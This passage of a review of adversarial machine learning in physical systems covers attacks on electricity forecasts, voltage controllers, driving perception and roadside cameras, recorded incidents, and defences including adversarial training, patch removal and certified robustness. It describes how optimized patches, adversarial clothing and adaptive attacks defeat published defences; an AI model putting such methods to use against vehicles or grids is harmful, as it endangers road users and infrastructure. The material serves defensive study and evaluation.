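For example, suppose the true prices in three hours are €40, €60 and €110, which average €70. If the forecast is €50 too high in every hour, the first hour still looks cheapest and the factory's plan does not change. If an attacker mirrors the prices around the average, the forecast becomes €100, €80 and €30, and the factory produces the most in the hour when the true price is €110.

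Without an attack, flexible production saved 3.2% to 8.3% of electricity costs, depending on the factory's spare capacity. Factories kept about 90% of these savings under small attacks that the researchers thought a person might not notice. Much larger mirroring attacks eliminated the savings of the most flexible factories. For most firms, the risk of such attacks is therefore a weak reason to give up flexible production. As with the stop signs that cars still obeyed, the size of a model's error does not reliably indicate how much harm it causes.

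### Attacks on learned voltage control

People can still check a plan affected by a false forecast, but a learned controller acts directly on the grid. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning controller for a simulated 123-bus network with 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the controller adjusts inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries to keep voltages within 5% of normal and reduce power losses.

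The white-box attacker falsifies the voltage readings, using projected gradient descent to steer the controller towards the action the controller rates worst. The researchers simulated 50 days and counted the buses outside the voltage limits at each hour. The attack raised the total from 650 violations to 5,437. A one-step attack caused 3,000, even though more of its false readings were at the maximum permitted size.

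The team then trained new controllers on readings altered by the attacks. The controller trained against projected gradient descent, the stronger attack, had no violations under either attack. The controller trained against the one-step attack had none under that attack but 257 under projected gradient descent.

Adversarial training may not account for all of the improvement. The original controller was a weak baseline, since it caused 650 violations without any attack and learned more slowly than the other two. The attacker could also change each reading by up to 10% of the normal voltage, twice the permitted deviation. A residual test might have caught some of these changes, but the simulation did not include one.

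Learned controllers can also reroute power by changing how lines connect at substations. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that includes experiments on a 14-bus grid, found that these controllers struggled in adversarial test settings.

### Small grids, old data and assumed access

The largest grid in these studies has 300 buses, while national transmission grids have thousands. Three of the studies use versions of the same 123-bus network, so their results are less independent than they appear. The reinforcement-learning survey describes the gap between test cases and real grids as a significant challenge. The simulations also leave out human operators, who might call a substation when a reading looks odd or might approve a bad plan because they trust the software.

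The SWaT attack data dates from 2015. Researchers have used it so often that newer detectors may work better on its 36 attacks than they would on attacks against a different plant. Real plants also change over the years as pumps wear out and operators alter the process, and eleven days of data capture little of that change.

The largest assumption in these studies is the attacker's access. Most of the attackers can already change messages inside the control network, and many know the detector's parameters. Such an attacker may also be able to operate pumps or circuit breakers directly. False data would then mainly hide the damage and delay the response, although in state estimation it can also lead operators to take harmful actions. Attacks through weather data need the least access, because the data comes from outside and an attacker may be able to query the forecasting service.

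## Recorded incidents and surveys of practitioners

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described so far. News reports, regulators' files, incident databases and surveys of engineers describe actions by others, including many cases of people obstructing or damaging machines and a few staged demonstrations. There appears to be no publicly documented case of someone outside research using an optimized pattern to mislead the learned model in a driverless car, a drone or an industrial plant.

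### What the incident databases contain

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine databases of AI incidents, with entry counts updated to July 2026. The largest, run by the OECD, had more than 16,600 entries, and the AI Incident Database had more than 1,500. These totals are a poor measure of attacks because they include cases with no attacker, such as unethical uses of AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) analyses 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database and notes that they also cover discrimination and misinformation.

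Most of the nine databases rely on media articles, and only three contain incidents that others can reproduce. A journalist can report that a car stopped but seldom has the sensor data to find out why. Bieringer and colleagues give examples of real attacks, including bypassed malware detectors and manipulated search results, but none on a vehicle or an industrial plant.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with new ones and found just 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because organizations had not followed ordinary security practices.

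### Traffic cones and closed ramps

A man in Denver has repeatedly stopped Waymo's cars with a Toyota Corolla and traffic cones. He pulls in front of a car so that it stops, sets out cones to keep it there, and throws eggs at it, according to Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026). Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* summarizes a police report, obtained by the Denver Post, in which police link him to about 30 incidents since the service opened in the city in September 2026.

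His motive is unknown. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that his car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service. The district attorney's office has not pressed charges, saying there was no damage, although a Waymo representative put the total cost at about $2,000.

The cones stop the car because it recognizes them correctly and treats the area behind them as closed, as road workers would want. A more robust detector would therefore not help the car, which has no driver to get out and move the cone.

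In July 2023, activists in San Francisco had already placed traffic cones on the hoods of cars run by Waymo and its then competitor Cruise. SFist (2023) was sceptical at first, because the activists' video contained only clips of two or three seconds, and neither company would confirm or deny that the trick worked. A KQED reporter then described two masked people putting a cone on a driverless car, which turned on its flashing lights and stayed where it was. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little impact on its fleet. The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* quotes Waymo's reply that the activists misunderstood how its cars operate. The reports establish that a car stopped, but not which part of its software was responsible. The car may have recognized a cone, or only detected that something was blocking a sensor.

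In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 of its cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). Nobody reported an attacker, but if someone had tampered with the signs at one of those ramps, the regulator's record could have looked much the same.

### Jamming and false satellite signals

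Deliberate interference with satellite navigation is common outside research. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, and a spoofer replaces them with stronger fake ones. Pilots and ships' crews have reported jamming and spoofing for years, especially near war zones.

The position calculation is ordinary geometry, so these attacks work whether or not the vehicle contains a learned model. They show that people will attack a sensor when they have the equipment and a clear reason, but they are not evidence that anyone attacks learned perception.

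Position spoofing of aircraft and ships is better recorded than attacks on driverless cars. Aircraft and ships broadcast their positions, so outsiders can detect spoofing when many of them suddenly report the same impossible location. Driverless cars do not broadcast their camera footage or the outputs of their detectors.

### A car wrapped against roadside cameras

Flock Safety's roadside cameras read number plates and also identify cars by details such as make, colour and roof racks. In August 2026, at the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen presented a vinyl wrap meant to defeat them. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, he had run about 31 million tests before wrapping a Toyota Yaris. He said that a Flock camera had recorded the wrapped Yaris but had not classified it as a car. At that point, the only evidence that the wrap worked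 was his own account of this one test.

A fuller account the next month weakened the claim. Carscoops (2026) describes a test by Swearingen's project, noRecognition, and the car channel Donut Media. Without the wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says the camera saves a photo only at 75% confidence or higher. With the body of the car wrapped, the camera still detected it, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

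This was a staged demonstration on a real product, and no independent group has confirmed it. Carscoops mentions no comparison with plain vinyl over the same surfaces, so the covered windows may have mattered more than the pattern. Even if the pattern works, it would have to work throughout every pass, as would a patch that hides a stop sign from a car with spatial memory.

Adding false plates to a plate reader's records is easier than hiding a car from it. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes clothes that the designer Kate Rose showed at an earlier Def Con. They are printed with pictures of number plates, which plate readers record as real. Like the painted car in PHANTOM, the print resembles what it imitates, so it needs no optimization.

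Other opponents of the cameras use cruder methods. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that people are trying physical barriers as well as AI-generated patterns, and *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (OPB, 2026) reports that some damage the cameras. Damaging a camera requires no knowledge of the software and works on any model.

### What engineers say they have met

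Surveys can uncover incidents that companies never publish. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows, and the researchers asked these respondents to describe what had happened.

| What the reply described | People |
| --- | --- |
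| Misleading inputs to a model | 3 |
| Corrupted training data | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another attack not aimed at a model | 4 |
| Too little to classify | 9 |

Only five people, or 3.6% of the sample, therefore described an attack on a model. In one of the three cases of misleading inputs, job applicants gamed a recruitment system. In the other two, autonomous vehicles misread images and planned dangerous paths, but the people who reported these cases doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one of the poisoning cases, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

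The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample was not random. Nine people declined because they knew too little, had not encountered the problem or thought it irrelevant. Their absence may make attacks look more common than they are. Another declined for confidentiality reasons, which may have the opposite effect.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) present newer but much weaker evidence in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, but finding a vulnerability does not mean that anyone has exploited it. The sample also probably overrepresents people interested in security.

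The surveys contain less information about defences. In the 2022 survey, organizations that had experienced a circumvention had more protective measures, such as incident response plans. Attacks may have prompted those measures, or organizations with better monitoring may notice more attacks. About two thirds of Kakkad and colleagues' participants thought security measures could affect a model's accuracy, which may discourage companies from adopting them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites older interviews in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers named.

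### What access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports another survey, on whether outsiders had the access that attacks require. It covered 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, about 9% of whom worked in the car industry or for its suppliers. Only 4.1% said that outsiders could both inspect their model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. Another 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, and about 15% allowed fewer than 100, while ECLIPSE, the black-box attack on cat photographs, needed thousands of queries.

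These figures suggest that many laboratory attacks assume too much access, but they don't apply well to cars, because anyone beside a road can put something in front of a car's camera, whatever the manufacturer's rules on access. Of the participants, 48.1% adapted other people's models. If the original model is public, attacks on it may transfer to the adapted version, as they did to the robot models derived from OpenVLA.

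Most participants came from Europe and North America, and they reported only the access they knew about. None of the three surveys focused on operators of vehicles or industrial plants.

### Two explanations for the thin record

Attackers may not need optimized attacks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on input from 23 experts, reports that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, and have not yet used optimized attacks on a large scale. The paper is mainly about AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers, but the same reasoning applies to cars. A traffic cone can stop a robotaxi, whereas the laser system that hid a pedestrian cost thousands of dollars.

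The other possibility is that attacks occur and nobody recognizes them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* states that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realize, though this claim is not specific to cyber-physical systems. The 2023 survey asked participants how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested they carried little information, and the researchers could not use them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a company may delete its logs before it recognizes a compromise that developed slowly. Failed attacks are even less likely to leave a record. For example, if a car's tracker ignores a false detection, the car drives on and nobody has a reason to investigate.

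The first explanation is convincing when people want to disrupt a service openly, since crude methods work and witnesses can see them. It is less convincing when an attacker wants to cause a crash that looks like an accident. If such an attack succeeded, it would probably be recorded as an ordinary failure, so the record would contain mostly crude attacks even if subtle ones were also happening.

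### Reporting that could settle the question

How much an empty record proves depends on how likely an attack is to enter it. Let *q* be the probability that someone notices an attack, recognizes it as deliberate and reports it. If *A* independent attacks take place, the chance that none of them enters the record is

(1 − *q*)ᴬ

The chance that every attack goes unrecorded is 3% for five attacks if *q* is 0.5, and 37% for a hundred attacks if *q* is 0.01. None of these surveys measured *q*. Operators could estimate part of it by staging attacks on a closed course without telling the staff who review incidents, then counting how many the staff identify.

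To improve incident reports, Bieringer and colleagues propose a standard format that includes the exact model version, its intended use, its suppliers and existing protections. The format describes vulnerabilities separately from incidents, because one vulnerability can lead to several incidents. They expect mandatory reporting, for example under the EU's AI Act, to produce more first-hand accounts. Companies may still hesitate to share details, and the experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues worried that incident reports could leak sensitive data.

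The most useful record for vehicles would be the raw sensor data from the seconds before an unexplained stop, swerve or near miss. Investigators could replay the data through the same version of the model, mask a suspicious object and check whether the error disappears. They could also replace the object with a random pattern of similar colours. An optimized pattern should cause far more errors than a random one, as it did in the LIBERO tests.

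Companies would also have to publish how many unexplained events they had examined, including those that turned out to have accidental causes. If they checked thousands and found only glare, worn road markings and cones, that would be strong evidence that optimized attacks are rare. Finding even a few optimized patterns that nobody had noticed at the time would show that the present record is missing attacks.

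## Experiments on defences for perception

Engineers can defend a perception model by training it differently, cleaning its input or checking its output against other information. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviews 237 papers and concludes that a defence for an autonomous machine also has to work in real time, adapt to new attacks, be interpretable and use little computing power. Several of the defences below are too slow for real-time use.

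### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two parts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's search for the most damaging change within the limit ε. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss from that change. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images with projected gradient descent and then trains the model on the results. With ten attack steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as long as usual, but the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

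RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. Mądry and colleagues' model scores 87.14% and 44.04%. The leading model, from 2024, was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images and scores 93.68% and 73.71%. More data and larger models may not close the remaining gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too.

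The leader is only one point less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary network on the leaderboard, but that network is much smaller, so the gap may understate the accuracy lost to robustness. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, *VanillaBench* found that robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same architecture. The most robust model classified 78.80% of unaltered images correctly and 62.12% of attacked ones, with a limit of 4/255. The best ordinary model reached 91% on unaltered images.

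Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine kinds of attack in which worst-case accuracy across the attacks fell below random guessing. Most research on adversarial training concerns tiny changes to whole images, although *PBCAT* (2025) adapts the method for object detectors that face physical attacks.

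### Finding and removing patches

A printed patch can change pixels as much as the attacker likes, but it covers only part of the image. Many defences try to find the patch and blank it out before the detector runs.

One clue is entropy, which measures how varied the pixels in a small window are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. A piece of road with four equally common shades has an entropy of 2 bits, and a busy pattern with 64 equally common shades has 6. A defence called Jedi marks windows with high entropy, uses a network to complete the outline of the suspicious region, and fills the region in to match its surroundings.

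*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven defences against patches that hide people from detectors. The table shows six of them. Average precision combines the share of people the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The last column describes attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

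| Defence | What it looks for | Average precision | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Regions unlike those in ordinary images | 76.5 | Weakens it |
| PAD | Regions that differ from their surroundings in information content and compression | 76.1 | Little effect |
| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training data | 75.9 | Weakens it |
| LGS | Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6 | Weakens it |
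| SAC | Patches like those in its training data | 60.9 | Easily defeats it |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9 | Little effect |

SAC was the fastest at 44 milliseconds per image, while NutNet took 71 milliseconds and PAD took about 30 seconds. Even SAC would need faster hardware to keep up with 30 frames per second.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet stopped more attacks. A defence can disable a patch by covering only part of it, and if it covers too much, it can hide the person as well. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches, PAD performed worse than several other defences because it often mistook people for patches.

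The trained patch finders depend heavily on their training data. Against the AdvCloak pattern, SAC left the detector with an average precision of 4. Retraining SAC on a collection of 94 patch types, which did not include AdvCloak, raised the figure to 71. Adyolo, another trained defence, improved only from 18 to 22 in the same test.

Most of the defences helped little against patches that resemble natural pictures, but these patches also did less damage to begin with. The undefended detectors had an average precision of 71 to 73 against them, compared with 34 to 44 against three more conspicuous kinds of patch.

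### Why defences fail once attackers know about them

A defence can block an attacker's search without making the model more robust. Suppose it rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary attack can't use it to choose how to change the pixel. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and apply it only when checking the result. If the defence makes random changes, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them.

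Researchers have repeatedly published defences without testing them this way. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, ran it on more than 50 defended models, and found that the published figures were often too high by more than ten percentage points. Four of the published defences on RobustBench score below 2%. The choice of attack matters even for models with real robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one network's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs was 48.4% against projected gradient descent and 42.4% against AutoAttack.

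AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a defence can appear more robust against it than against an attack designed for that defence. One CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when testers adapted the attack to an extra processing step in the model. Another model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when they added attacks generated using a related model.

Physical attacks on object detectors cause larger drops. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed patterns on shirts and trousers and filmed two people turning in circles. They counted an attack as successful in an image if the detector Faster R-CNN did not find the person.

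Clothes designed against the undefended detector hid people in 96.09% of images. Against an adversarially trained version, the same clothes worked in only 5.47%, even though that version's training had included only tiny pixel changes. But when the researchers designed new clothes against this version, the success rate rose to 76.56%.

They then designed one set of clothes against three versions of the detector at once: the undefended one, the adversarially trained one, and one that limits unusually strong internal responses. This set succeeded in at least 64.84% of images against each of nine defences, including seven that were not used to design it. SAC and NAPGuard had the same failure rates as the undefended detector for all four sets of clothes, so these two defences probably found nothing to remove. Both search for patches and may not detect a pattern that covers the whole body.

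Enlarging a patch can be enough to defeat a defence. The method that limits internal responses worked against a patch of the usual size, even when the attacker had designed it to beat the method. When the patch was 50% wider and taller, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one.

A fair test lets the attacker optimize against the complete defended system, including its random steps. It also includes attacks that use no gradients or are developed on other models, since these can still work when the defended system's gradients are misleading. The tester should vary the patch's size and shape and report how many errors the defence causes on ordinary images.

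By this standard, PAD's resistance to adaptive attacks needs further testing. Zheng and colleagues attribute it partly to a large model inside PAD that makes the attack hard to optimize, and a better attack might overcome that. They give a stronger reason for Jedi's resistance, which is that patches with low entropy are weaker. Even so, the clothes designed against three detectors hid people in 87.50% of images when Jedi was used.

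### Defences on a driving model

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested defences on the model that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. The strongest attack altered the part of the image containing that vehicle. The table shows the average error in metres under this attack. A positive error means the model overestimates the distance, so the car may brake too late.

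| Defence | Vehicle 0–20 m ahead | Vehicle 60–80 m ahead | Extra time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | none |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 2.2 | about 20 ms |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.9 | 0.9 | about 20 ms |
| Random changes to the image | 5.0 | −21.3 | about 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on four attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 | none |
| Repair with a diffusion model | 5.0 | −3.8 | 1–2 s |

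The random changes greatly reduced the error at short range but made a vehicle 70 metres away seem about 50 metres away, which could cause needless braking. The diffusion model, which reconstructs a plausible clean image, did well at both distances but is far too slow. Adversarial training had the best balance of accuracy and speed.

The researchers warn that adversarial training harms long-range estimates, citing the retrained model's average error of −43 metres at distances of 60 to 80 metres. That figure comes from the test with random noise, the weakest of the four attacks. Under the other three, the average error at that range was below 1.5 metres, so the −43 may reflect a problem with that one test. Positive and negative errors also cancel out in these averages, which can hide large errors in individual frames.

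Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested stop-sign detection with YOLOv8. A model trained on images with sticker-like changes scored 41% against the one-step gradient attack, while a model without this training scored 73%, so preparing for one attack had made the model more vulnerable to another. The strongest attack in the distance tests hardly affected sign detection, so those results are little evidence of how well the defences would work against a serious attack on signs.

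The researchers appear to have used the same attack images before and after adding each defence, so the errors in the table are probably lower than those an adaptive attacker could cause.

### Comparing frames, sensors and physical expectations

Other defences check for contradictions in what the system perceives. Real objects move continuously, so a car that appears 10 metres ahead without having been visible at 15 metres is suspicious. But a child who steps out from behind a parked van also appears suddenly. A system that waits for several consistent frames before it reacts will reject more false objects, but it will also brake later for real ones.

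An object's size can also reveal that it is fake. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object's height in metres is its height in pixels times its distance in metres, divided by 1,000. A picture of a pedestrian that appears 200 pixels tall on a wall 20 metres away would therefore be 4 metres tall. An attacker who knows about this check can make the picture life-size, but a LiDAR could still detect that it is flat. These checks work better against appearing attacks than against hiding attacks, which leave no object to examine.

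Sensor fusion can correct a false measurement if the other sensors have enough influence. Suppose the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away, radar measures this correctly, and an attack makes the camera model estimate 58 metres. A simple fusion rule takes a weighted average:

d = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Weighting the radar nine times as heavily as the camera gives a result of 23.8 metres. The reverse weighting gives 54.2 metres, and the correct radar measurement hardly helps.

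If a system with two sensors requires both to detect an object, an attacker can hide the object by misleading either one, but if the system accepts a detection from either sensor, the attacker can mislead one to make it detect an object that isn't there. With three sensors and a majority vote, the attacker has to mislead two. The vote helps less if one trick works on several sensors. For example, an object with an unusual shape can mislead a camera and a LiDAR together, because its shape affects both the picture and the returning laser pulses.

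Learned fusion has no fixed weights that an engineer can inspect. *AD²* attacked only the cameras of two driving models that combine camera and LiDAR data, Transfuser and Interfuser. Blurring every frame, which an attacker might do by aiming sound at a camera's image stabilizer, cut Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5, even though the LiDAR data was unaltered.

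Less severe attacks had erratic effects. Simulated electromagnetic interference on every fourth frame left Transfuser's score at 100, while the same interference on every eleventh frame cut it to 21.6. All the tests used one 1,130-metre route, so a single badly timed collision could decide the score.

### A detector with a perfect score

*AD²* also presents a detector of the same name that runs alongside the driving model and does not need access to its internals. It takes two consecutive sets of images from three cameras with overlapping views. One network reduces each image to 64 numbers, a second compares these numbers across the three cameras, and a third compares the two sets. The detector then labels the current images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur, electromagnetic interference, or small pixel changes that create ghost objects.

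The researchers trained AD² on one simulated route and tested it on another. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones. CyberDet, an older detector, was 98.1% accurate and mislabelled 2.5% of the normal samples as attacks. AD² was also faster, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample compared with CyberDet's 0.26.

The detector achieved its perfect score on the three attacks it was trained on. The researchers did not test it on a new kind of attack or against an attacker who knew about it. They argue that an adaptive attacker would need very precise sound or radio signals. This argument is plausible for two of the attacks but weaker for the third, which changes pixels digitally. A printed patch also may not cause the inconsistencies that AD² looks for, since it is a real object that all the cameras record in the right place.

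### False alarms at 30 frames per second

A detector with a low false-alarm rate per frame can still raise many false alarms per hour. At 30 frames per second, a car processes 108,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame produces 108 false alarms an hour, or one every 33 seconds. CyberDet's rate of 2.5% would produce 2,700 an hour.

Attacks are also rare, so nearly all alarms would be false. Let *p* be the share of frames under attack, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

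*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a fleet encounters one three-second attack in 10,000 hours of driving, and the detector catches 99% of attacked frames. With *f* at 0.1%, the detector would raise about 89 correct alarms and about 1.08 million false ones, so only one alarm in roughly 12,000 would be real.

AD² raised no false alarms in its test, but 1,780 normal samples are too few to rule out frequent false alarms. If the samples were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or about 180 false alarms an hour. The samples were a second apart, so they represent at most half an hour of driving. A tester would need about 3,000 hours without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than one per 1,000 hours.

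Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three consecutive ones at a rate of 0.1% would occur about once in 9,000 hours, and waiting for three alarms would take only a tenth of a second. But a reflection that triggers one false alarm will often trigger the next, so the real improvement would be smaller and could be measured only with long recordings of ordinary driving.

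The right response to an alarm depends on the rate of false alarms. *AD²* suggests a safe halt or a switch to a backup controller. Halting several times an hour for no reason would itself be dangerous, but more false alarms could be tolerated if the car only slowed slightly or gave more weight to its radar.

### Emergency braking and the driver

Some protections do not need to recognize an attack. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic emergency braking, a simulated driver and other interventions with OpenPilot in the driving simulator MetaDrive.

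Emergency braking depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In this study, the car began braking when that time, in seconds, fell below its own speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. A car travelling at 50 mph behind another at 30 mph has a threshold of 5.9 seconds and a closing speed of 8.9 metres per second. At 20 metres, the time to collision is 2.2 seconds, so the car brakes at full force. If an attack adds 38 metres to the measured distance, the calculated time is 6.5 seconds and the car does not brake.

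The researchers inserted errors directly into the model's output instead of showing it patches, so the tests start from the assumption that the attack has already worked. The sizes of the errors came from earlier patch studies. One kind of error made the vehicle ahead seem farther away, another bent the planned path by 3%, and a third combined the two. Each kind was tested in 120 runs. Without protection, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each protection prevented.

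| Protection | False distance | False path | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Emergency braking with the misled data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver, plus limits on the car's commands | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, command limits and independent braking | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
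| Learned backup controller | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

For false distances, a separate sensor raised the share of accidents prevented from a fifth to 100%. Emergency braking also prevented some lane departures by stopping the car in time. The learned controller prevented nearly all forward collisions in the false-distance runs, but in two thirds of those runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

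Against the combined attack, the driver alone did better than the driver with emergency braking and command limits. Chen, Xiao and colleagues blame the braking, which had priority over the driver, but their figures suggest that the command limits were responsible. Adding only the limits lowered the driver's success from 69.2% to 38.3%, and then adding emergency braking raised it to 51.7%. The researchers did not test the driver and emergency braking without the limits, so the study does not establish that the driver and the braking conflict.

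The driver's attention mattered most when the car steered wrongly. A driver who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of the accidents caused by false paths, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%.

OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack, mostly when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, so some of the accidents would have happened anyway. The simulated emergency brake may be more dependable than a real one, since the Toyota Camry's emergency brake never activated in the dirty-road experiment.

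## Mathematical guarantees and safety by design

A mathematical proof, unlike a test, covers every attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Some proofs concern one model's output for one image, and others cover the motion of a whole machine.

### Voting over noisy copies of an image

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a robustness guarantee that works with any image classifier. Their method adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and outputs the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can have little effect on how often each answer comes up.

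Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. R limits the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

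If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified models, includes a result that helps explain the formula. With smoothing, the difference Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) can shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of change in the image. Here the difference starts at 4.65 and can fall by at most 4 per unit, so it cannot reach zero before the change reaches 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

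Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from samples, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.6 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 1.9. A car that certified every image from a 30-frame-per-second camera with 10,000 copies would need to run its model 300,000 times per second.

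*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast and much higher certified accuracy. However, its calculation approximates the network as linear near each image. The 2019 theorem does not need this approximation, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare.

### Networks with a limited rate of change

Another way to get a guarantee is to build a network whose output cannot change much when its input changes slightly. A Lipschitz constant K is an upper limit on how much the output changes per unit of change in the input. If a model chooses between two classes by the sign of its score f(x), no input change smaller than |f(x)|/K can reverse the decision. For example, if the score is 0.8 and K is 2, no input change smaller than 0.4 can reverse it.

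Engineers can bound a deep network's constant by multiplying the constants of its layers, but the result is often far too pessimistic. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a K of 1,024, which shrinks the radius in this example to 0.0008. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that rotate the data without stretching it, so each layer has a constant of 1, and so does the whole network. One run of the model gives both the answer and an exact certificate.

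Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly, with a proof that no change up to a stated limit would alter the classification. The table compares LipNeXt with the smoothed models from 2019. Later smoothing methods have improved on those models.

| Model | Test images | Largest total change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
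| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
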